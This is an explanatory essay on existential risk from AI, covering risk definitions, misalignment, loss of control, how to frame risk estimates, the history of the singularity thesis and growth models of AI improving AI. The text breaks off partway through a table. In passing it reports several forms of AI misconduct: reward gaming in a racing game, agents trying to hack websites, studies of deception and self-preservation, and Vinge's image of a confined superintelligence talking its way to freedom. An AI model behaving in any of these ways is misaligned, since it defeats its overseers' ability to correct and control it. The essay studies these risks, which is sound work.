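# Existential risk from AI, the singularity thesis and the comparison with near-term risks

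## What does it mean to say that AI threatens civilisation?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The oldest argument for it rests on the singularity, a point at which self-improving machine intelligence changes the world too fast and too deeply for earlier expectations to hold. This would supposedly happen through recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. If each generation of machines designs a better one and growth accelerates as a result, the process is called an intelligence explosion. Other arguments do not depend on such an explosion and start from misuse of AI, accidents, or institutions that slowly hand their decisions over to machines.

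Experts disagree about whether AI threatens civilisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that more than 100 experts contributed to, reports that some researchers find human extinction plausible. Others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Much of the disagreement is about future facts that nobody knows yet, but some of it is avoidable because it comes from people using the same words for different outcomes, dates and assumptions.

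### How bad a harm can be

A contained risk is a risk of serious harm that is limited in scale and leaves society able to recover and correct its course. For example, hiring software might mark down qualified applicants from one group. The people it rejects may lose a great deal, but someone can find the fault, compensate them and withdraw the software. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) groups such bias with self-driving car crashes and leaks of private data, and cites a public database of over 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm.

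A global catastrophe is harm on the scale of millions of deaths or more, from which civilisation could still recover. One example would be a pandemic caused by a pathogen that someone had used AI to design. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models after tests failed to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. The threshold for a global catastrophe is a matter of convention. Grey and Segerie put it at about a tenth of the world's population, counting people affected rather than killed, so mass unemployment could qualify even if nobody died.

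An existential risk threatens permanent harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. By that standard, a conventional world war is "endurable", and so is a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom added that endurable does not mean acceptable. An AI example of an existential risk is a system far more capable than its makers that takes over the running of the world and that nobody can ever again switch off or overrule.

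"Destroying civilisation" can still mean several things. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three:

- **Human extinction** means that no living person remains. A disaster that killed billions would fall short of it, so anyone who predicts extinction owes an account of how the last scattered survivors die.
- **Irreversible collapse** means that people survive but can never regain the capacity for a viable civilisation. Recovery need not bring back today's states or technologies, and a dark age of several centuries does not qualify if a way back remains.
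- **Permanent disempowerment** means that people lose, for good, any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. They might be numerous, healthy and rich.

Whether disempowerment should be classed with extinction depends partly on one's values, as Sienicki and Sienicki concede. Someone who cares mainly about comfort may think humanity would lose little by losing power if it stayed prosperous.

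The concept of existential catastrophe is also unclear in other ways. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it not completely clear what the term means and surveys rival definitions, which differ partly on whether a catastrophe depends on how things turn out or on humanity's prospects at the time. Suppose an AI-backed dictatorship takes over the world and has a 90% chance of lasting for ever. The takeover is already a catastrophe if judged by prospects, but if judged by outcome, nobody can be sure until the regime falls or outlasts everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki judge by outcome, so on their account poor odds of recovery do not make a collapse irreversible. Their definition is tidy, but it makes permanence almost impossible to observe. A long period without recovery proves nothing by itself, so the case for permanence has to rest on reasons why recovery is impossible.

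### The machines, and two ways to lose hold of them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every domain, including scientific research and strategy. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is neither, because it can only play chess. Neither term implies consciousness, and the arguments that such AI would be dangerous do not depend on it.

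Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. "Pursues" describes where the system's behaviour leads and implies nothing about feelings. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, describes a well-known case. Developers trained an AI agent, a program that acts step by step towards a goal, on a computer racing game. They rewarded it for points and expected it to win races, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

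A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to a location rather than to the coin, and nothing in training had distinguished the two.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from misalignment. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but a misaligned one may too if the safety measures around it are good enough. Bengio and colleagues list three requirements for severe loss of control: the AI must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and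 people must have deployed it somewhere with the access and opportunity to do so.

Not every loss of control is existential. Uuk and colleagues report a scale that runs from mere deviation, through "bounded" loss of control, which is severe but can be interrupted by people, to "strict" loss of control, which is severe and hard to end. Present incidents fall well below the top of this scale. Misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), but these attempts are contained.

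### How bad, and how soon

People often divide the dangers of AI into "near-term" and "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that these labels combine four separate things, which are how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme. People then treat biased software as a present, well-understood and limited problem, and superintelligence as a remote, speculative and vast one. This makes it hard to see that a vast harm could come soon.

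Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of someone confusing how large a threat is with how soon it might arrive. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could be an existential threat by citing survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was imminent.

Timing matters when setting priorities. A July 2025 Brookings commentary accepted that superintelligence could pose extreme risks, but ranked them below present harms because AGI seemed remote, which left plenty of time to prepare. That reasoning is sound, but it depends on the forecast, which rested on the observation that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. By November 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* was urging policymakers to pay attention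 to the danger of misaligned agents taking the lead in AI research. Without the assumption that AGI is remote, Brookings' own reasoning supports working on existential risk now.

A near-term risk is a risk from AI that exists now or that people expect within about five years, whatever its size. A risk can therefore be large or small, and near-term or later, which gives four combinations.

| | Contained | Existential |
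|---|---|---|
| **Soon** (now or within about five years) | Fraud with AI-generated content; biased hiring software; AI agents that try to hack government websites | Developers build superintelligence within a few years and people permanently lose control of it |
| **Late** (more than about five years away) | Decades of data-hungry AI wear down norms of privacy, and new laws later restore them | Developers build superintelligence late in the century and people permanently lose control of it |

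The two entries on the right describe the same disaster at different dates. If superintelligence is a few years away, as some forecasters now think, its existential risk is also a near-term risk, and it is a mistake to treat the two as opposites. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect the cell for late, contained harms, because those who study today's systems look at immediate effects and those who look far ahead study much more advanced machines.

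Global catastrophes fall between the columns and could come in either row. The columns are also connected by existential risk factors, which do not themselves end civilisation but make an existential catastrophe from another source more likely. For example, disinformation that left governments unable to agree on basic facts might kill nobody directly and still make a nuclear war harder to avert.

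### What an estimate of the threat must specify

Nobody could check the claim "There is a 10% chance that AI destroys civilisation", or compare it with another estimate, without knowing what outcome it refers to, what period it covers, what conditions it assumes and what the probability represents. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for much the same information about any extinction figure.

Estimates of the risk from AI can vary widely depending on the outcome they cover. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about 8% for extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI in the near future. Quoting only the smaller figure as "the risk from AI" would leave out most of the risk that the post estimates.

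Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to lay the pieces out. Call an AI-caused disaster on the scale of civilisation C, and any of their three existential outcomes E. Let Q be the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if the disaster happens. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Sienicki and Sienicki supply no estimates, but with invented numbers, a 10% chance of the disaster and an 80% chance of avoiding the worst after it make the first term 2%. The last term covers futures in which people permanently lose their influence without any disaster. It is easy to forget, and leaving it out means assuming that its probability is zero. People can use the formula to identify whether they disagree about the chance of disaster, the chance of recovery or the chance of losing influence without a disaster.

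The period an estimate covers matters just as much. A steady risk of 1% a year comes to a little under 10% over a decade and about 63% over a century, so two people with identical beliefs can publish very different figures.

Estimates of the risk also depend on the conditions attached to them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes its gravest scenarios conditional on companies building AGI as they plan. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if superintelligence arrives by 2040 and at zero otherwise, and thinks there is a 50% chance it will arrive by then. Their overall estimate is 10%, and either figure accurately reflects their view. Forecasters should also state whether they assume safeguards will improve, stay the same or weaken under competition. A forecast that assumes present safeguards is a warning about what happens if nobody improves them,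 but it can't settle what will happen if someone does.

People confuse the probability of a catastrophe with its severity and with the quality of the evidence for it. On severity, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns against dismissing unlikely events as unrealistic, since an event with low probability and very high severity can be just as worrying as a likely one. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has the same expected harm as a thousand certain deaths. On the evidence, Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of AI systems released up to mid-2025, looking for eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating refers to the quality of the evidence, much of which comes from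 artificial test settings, and does not mean that the risk is small.

### Gross and net risk

Gross existential risk from AI is the chance that AI itself causes an existential catastrophe over a stated period. Net existential risk is total existential risk with advanced AI minus total existential risk without it, over the same period. If AI posed a serious danger itself but reduced the risk from pandemics and nuclear war by an even larger amount, gross risk would be high and net risk would be negative. If AI instead made those other dangers worse, net risk would exceed gross risk.

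Bengio and colleagues use a similar comparison for single products. The "marginal risk" of releasing a model is the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The comparison is much harder for AI as a whole, because it requires describing a world that never built advanced AI, which nobody can observe.

Judging the threat therefore requires answering several questions. Can AI improve AI in a runaway process that outstrips human intelligence, and has that process begun? Would it destroy civilisation? Could AI destroy civilisation in other ways, without runaway growth? What harm is AI doing now, and what could it do in the next few years? How likely is the worst outcome? How much would advanced AI reduce dangers from other sources? And how should an uncertain chance of losing everything be weighed against smaller harms that are already happening?

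## Where did the theory of the singularity come from?

The theory of the singularity joins two older ideas. One is that machines will replace people as the dominant power on Earth. The other is that progress keeps speeding up and must eventually reach some kind of break. The British statistician I. J. Good connected them in 1965, when he argued that intelligent machines would speed up their own improvement.

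### Before the theory had a name

The first idea, that machines would surpass people, appears in Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that a New Zealand newspaper printed in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that people were breeding. Clocks had shrunk into watches, and he thought watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. He concluded that people were creating their own successors, and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to have good reason to be kind, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. Near the end, he nevertheless called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were slaves already.

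Butler was a satirist, and it is hard to tell how much of this he meant. But he described a comfortable form of permanent disempowerment. He also saw that his own reassurance was weak, because the machines would depend on people only until they could reproduce without help.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, made the same prediction in earnest in 1951. He said in a lecture that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) puts this lecture near the start of its timeline of arguments about AI risk. Turing also described a milder danger. Even if people kept the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic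 moments", he thought, the species would feel greatly humbled. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes this passage.

The second idea gave the theory its name. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician, recalls a conversation between Ulam and von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Ulam summarized the conversation in a single sentence, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word, and he did not mention intelligent machines. Von Neumann was worried about technology in general. In 1955 he had written that its effects were now as large as the Earth itself, so people could no longer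 absorb faster progress by spreading into new territory. He also wrote that "for progress there is no cure".

### The doomsday equation

In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted an equation to accelerating growth. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that the numbers closely followed a hyperbola:

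N = C / (t₀ − t)

Here N is the population, t is the date and C is about 179 billion. The date t₀, when the population becomes infinite, came out at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. (The fitted curve raised the bottom of the fraction to the power 0.99, which later authors usually round to 1.)

On this curve, the population doubles whenever the time left before t₀ halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The curve gives about 2.7 billion people in 1960, 5.4 billion in mid-1993 and 10.7 billion in early 2010. Under exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time and the total never becomes infinite.

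Von Foerster and his colleagues had a reason to expect the human population to follow a hyperbola. In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. But people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming the limits of its environment. If the growth rate per person rises in proportion to the number of people, N, then dN/dt = N²/C for some constant C, whose solution is a hyperbola.

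The exact date was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that it was von Foerster's birthday. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), the three researchers did not believe the population would become infinite. They were worried about overcrowding and wanted people to limit families to a little over two children.

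The world had a little over 8.2 billion people on 13 November 2026, judging by the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), which projected 8.2 billion for July. The equation gave a figure of 179 billion for one year before that date.

The fit failed because the feedback behind it broke down. More people had made more discoveries, and those discoveries had allowed more people to live. But population growth slowed from the 1960s, as richer and healthier people chose to have fewer children. Technology kept improving, but the number of people who could improve it no longer grew to match. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as the cancellation of the singularity, and suggests that AI might revive it by turning money directly into researchers, without anyone having to raise and educate more children first.

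Demographers marginalized the equation after the gap between its curve and the data became clear in the late 1970s, according to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025). Yakovenko partly defends it, using data up to 2023 to show that a hyperbola describes growth from about 1700 to 2000, though not the rest of history. He attributes the change of pace to fossil fuels. His replacement curve peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion people, while the Census Bureau expects 9 billion by 2039 and a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. The Bureau's method is the better guide because it works from births, deaths and migration in each country, whereas Yakovenko's peak, like von Foerster's doomsday, comes from extending a curve.

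World output figures could have misled people in the same way. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model*, the figures from the year 1 to 1973 would have put an "economic doomsday" on 23 July 2005. A hyperbola that fits centuries of data is evidence that some feedback operated in those centuries, but it doesn't show whether the feedback will last. The same caution applies to curves of AI progress.

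### Good's argument, sentence by sentence

Good had worked with Turing to break German codes during the Second World War. By 1959 he already had most of the theory. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled things, so the important task was to give them the aim of serving people.

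The famous version of the theory takes up three sentences of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The first defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is roughly what later writers call superintelligence. Good does not yet claim in that sentence that anyone could build one.

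Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. Since people designed the first such machine, any machine it designs should be better still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument has two gaps. A machine that outdoes any one person might still not outdo the thousands of people who built it together, although Good could reply that many copies of it would. The larger gap is in his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which holds only if each improvement helps enough with the next. If the first redesign made the machine 10% better, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, it would keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% beyond its starting point. The philosopher David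 Chalmers later wrote a formal version of the argument that makes this assumption explicit.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people "need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is strange because Good expected the machine itself to supply the method of control, so people would have to trust its answer before they had any way to make it trustworthy. Some retellings omit the condition. For example, an online collection of Good's quotations stops at "need ever make".

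In 1965 Good thought it was more dangerous not to have an ultraintelligent machine than to have one. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building one early. In a 1998 autobiographical note, which the writer James Barrat published, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing a takeover by machines.

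Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He was more accurate about what it would be made of, since he expected "vast artificial neural circuitry" and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

### Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil set dates

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, attached the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. The earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for the word is from his 1983 article in *Omni* magazine. He wrote that when people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly complaining, as a novelist, that he could not write a believable story set more than a century ahead unless he put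 a nuclear war in between to slow things down.

Ten years later, Vinge gave a talk on the subject at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) acknowledged that von Neumann had used the word, but thought he had meant ordinary progress at great speed. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He thought it might come from AI, but also from computer networks that "wake up", from biological improvements to the brain, or from people working closely with computers. He thought this last route could well be easier than building AI from nothing.

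Vinge was also more worried than Good had been in 1965. He thought Good had described the runaway correctly but overlooked its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that anyone could lock it up, and compared it to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. Such a prisoner has a year to think for every half-minute of the guards' time, and could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge also argued that strict built-in rules would make the machine less capable, so competitors would prefer machines without them, and that competition would defeat a ban as well. He saw human extinction as one possible result, and perhaps not the scariest. He thought people could still influence the conditions in which the singularity began.

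Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) that AI improves about as fast as researchers get better computers. He estimated the brain's processing power at about 100 trillion instructions per second, extended the trend in computing and concluded that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. That forecast has held up fairly well, since the fastest consumer graphics cards now do a comparable amount of arithmetic.

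His forecasts of what the machines would do were less successful. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he expected human-level AI by 2010, but a decade later, in *Robot*, Moravec (1999) moved the date to 2040 and expected machines to surpass people by 2050. In *Rise of the Robots* he also predicted that by 2010 there would be person-sized robots with roughly the mental abilities of a lizard that could dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish, but nobody was selling one in 2010. The difficulty was that fast hardware is of limited use until someone works out what to run on it. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy thought in the 1970s that existing computers were already fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. McCarthy was probably wrong about the computers but right that AI needed new ideas.

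In a 1995 interview, included in a collection of predictions at Elon University, Moravec said that robots would "render us extinct in our present form" and called this the best thing people could hope for. He thought of the robots as humanity's children. Whether this outcome counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Humans would be extinct, but Bostrom's 2002 definition refers to intelligent life originating on Earth, which would include Moravec's robots.

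The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He argued that information technology improves along smooth exponential curves, and that people will merge with their machines instead of being surpassed by them. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024.

| Forecast | Event | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
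|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI | By 2010 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Human-level AI, then the singularity | 2029, then 2045 | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1999 | Human-level machines, then machines that surpass people | 2040, then 2050 | Not yet due |

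The two forecasts whose dates have passed were both too early. This is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it is weaker evidence against the event itself. Kurzweil's date of 2029 seemed extravagant to many people when he published it, and some forecasters now expect superintelligence at about that time. Several technology executives went further in 2026 and declared that the singularity had already begun.

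### Three theories under one name

By the 2000s, people who said they believed in the singularity could mean different things by it. Yudkowsky (2007), a self-taught AI theorist, sorted their views into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

He called the first school accelerating change and put Kurzweil in it. Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.

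The core claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that minds smarter than human ones will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. In its strong form, the claim is that the future is absolutely unpredictable once such minds exist, because predicting what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least as intelligent. For example, predicting where the chess computer Deep Blue will move requires playing chess as well as Deep Blue does.

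Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. They start from the claim that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering more than one further improvement of similar size, until it produces superintelligence.

Although the core claims support one another, the strong claims conflict. Kurzweil, for example, predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, with progress following its usual curve throughout. If the strong explosion claim is right, progress should outpace that curve once machines do the research, because they would work at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. If the strong event horizon claim is right, nobody can predict anything about 2045. Citing Kurzweil's curves as evidence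 for Good's explosion therefore means using one theory to support another that contradicts it.

The event horizon claim also undermines arguments that superintelligence would be dangerous. If a superintelligence's behaviour were absolutely unpredictable, there would be no more reason to expect disaster than paradise. But the claim is too strong, because an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. A weak chess player can't predict Deep Blue's next move but can confidently predict who will win. An argument for catastrophe needs only this second kind of prediction.

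Vinge and Good each made claims that belong to more than one school. Vinge gave a date and described an intellectual runaway, and Good wrote that the explosion would change society in an "unimaginable" way, so the schools are better for classifying claims than people. The claims also imply different amounts of warning. If progress followed a smooth curve, governments would have years to see superintelligence coming, but an explosion might give them very little time.

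### Hope and dread part company

Good, Vinge and Moravec each mixed hope with dread. After 2000, separate organisations increasingly took up the hope and the dread. Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence sooner. He then came to think that superintelligence would not be benevolent unless its makers worked out how to make it so, and the institute turned to that problem. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

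In 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but optimists kept using the word "singularity". Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had already set up Singularity University, which taught business leaders to apply fast-improving technologies to humanity's problems.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) completed the shift away from the word "singularity", which Bostrom avoided because people used it in too many senses and it had picked up utopian associations. He kept Good's intelligence explosion, gave it a simple growth model, and argued in detail that the default outcome could be an existential catastrophe. *Machine Smart*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, summarized the book as advice to be "damn careful" about which intelligent machines we build. The audience had changed as well, and within a year Elon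 Musk had donated $10 million for research on keeping AI safe.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their signatures show that by 2023 the worry had reached the centre of the field. But the statement gave no probability, date or mechanism, so people with very different theories could sign it, and a signature does not show that the signer accepted an intelligence explosion.

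In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, went further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed this one too, but the heads of the three companies did not. Their absence is consistent with Vinge's 1993 prediction that competition would defeat any such ban.

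### Is it a religion?

Critics have long said that the singularity is a religious idea in technical language. The novelist Ken MacLeod had a character call it "the Rapture for nerds". In his introduction to *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview in *Scientific American*, the science journalist John Horgan compared Yudkowsky's beliefs to a leading geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus, and found both preposterous.

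The singularity thesis does resemble religious belief, and its primary texts contain many examples. Butler imagined "glorious creatures" free of sin, shame and sorrow. Good thought that man would probably build the "deus ex machina in his own image". Vinge wrote of a universe filled with benevolent gods, and Moravec of human transcendence. Kurzweil offers something close to eternal life. In these accounts, the end of the age is approaching, the well-informed can see it coming, and either paradise or destruction will follow.

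Yudkowsky complained that this kind of criticism ignores all three schools. It describes the sort of people who hold a belief but leaves out what they believe and why. The premises of Good's argument are true or false regardless of where they came from.

That reply is correct, but the critics still have a point. People who long for a transformation, or dread one, are likely to find weak arguments for it convincing, so it makes sense to give little weight to believers' enthusiasm and check their premises directly. Dismissing the idea because it sounds religious is the same mistake of judging an argument by how it feels.

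A better test is whether people who hold the idea say in advance what would count against it. Von Foerster used his equation to predict a specific day. Moravec published a record of how his predicted dates had changed. Vinge wrote that if the singularity were not going to happen, hardware improvements would level off because people would fail to automate the increasingly complex design work behind them. There would be some very powerful machines but no runaway improvement. Evidence can show whether AI can take over that design work and whether each gain then makes the next one easier.

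## Could AI that improves AI set off runaway growth?

Good's intelligence explosion would happen only if each improvement helps enough with the next one. Philosophers and economists have since worked out how much is enough and can state the condition in a short equation. The estimates published in 2026 are too uncertain to show whether AI meets this condition.

### Chalmers's version of the argument

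Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. What he calls AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
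3. If there is AI+, there will be superintelligence soon after.

He defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, so his conclusion could come true without anything feeling like an explosion.

Chalmers also adds "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or money, a ban, or unwillingness on the part of either people or machines. Chalmers thought that bans and unwillingness were the most likely defeaters. He claims only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it, so a successful worldwide ban would not refute him. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent the development of such systems, for fear that a foreign power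 would get there first.

One argument for premise 1 is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to reproduce what it does. Another is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should produce it faster. Critics could reply that the brain is not purely mechanical, or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. The premise could hold even if machines lacked consciousness or real understanding, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

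Premise 2 depends on how people build the first human-level AI, since some methods can't be improved to produce greater intelligence. Parents already create human-level intelligence, but they can't get superhuman children by reproducing better. Similarly, copying a brain more accurately wouldn't make the copy smarter than the original. With machine learning, however, developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems are built with machine learning, so the premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

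Premise 3 introduces the explosion. Suppose a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, and that this makes it 10% better at designing machines. It can then build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. If this continues, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in fifty generations. The argument assumes that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If the gains shrink from one generation to the next, the process can stall.

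Chalmers defends the thesis with the example of Turing. He suggests that a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person allowed Turing to invent a computer, while the average person invented nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He points out that it comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both objections are sound. The example shows that a gifted designer can matter a great deal, but it gives almost no evidence about much later rounds of improvement.

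Chalmers's argument needs less than the full thesis, though. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence, and it could be about programming ability instead of intelligence. That version would work if programs that are better at programming can write still better ones, and if other abilities that people care about improve along with programming. The second condition could fail, since AI might become superb at writing code while remaining mediocre at diplomacy.

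### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, as in 1, 2, 3, 4. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity on a finite date, as von Foerster's population curve did.

Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even doubling every two years, it would take 20 years. Most people who predict an explosion therefore mean something closer to hyperbolic growth.

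In Bostrom's 2014 model, the best-known example, intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" (the skilled effort that goes into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (the effort each further unit of intelligence requires). Bostrom assumed that constant human effort had been doubling the system's intelligence every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles.

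He then let the machine join in, with an effort proportional to its own intelligence. If I is intelligence and c is the constant human effort, this gives

dI/dt = I × (c + I)

Thorstad reports a timeline that starts when the machine contributes as much as all the people do. In it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity a few days later, at 18 months.

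The argument's weak point is its assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. Bostrom based this on Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, but the industry did not sustain that doubling with constant effort. If the difficulty of improvement (recalcitrance) stayed the same instead of falling, the machine's own efforts would produce only exponential growth. If it rose, growth would be slower still.

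### When AI does the research

Economists use a more flexible model, which lets ideas get harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI software. Leaving out a constant, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, and λ is the return to research effort. Doubling the researchers doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, but has a smaller effect if λ is lower, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The number β is how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

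With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth slows whenever β is above zero. If AI instead does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation makes the percentage growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β).

The outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If λ−β is 0.2, each doubling of A makes growth about 15% faster, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. The doublings take 6 months, then 5.2, then 4.5 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. If λ−β is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and growth slows but never stops.

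| λ−β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold rise | Time to a millionfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 35 months | 43 months |
| 0 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
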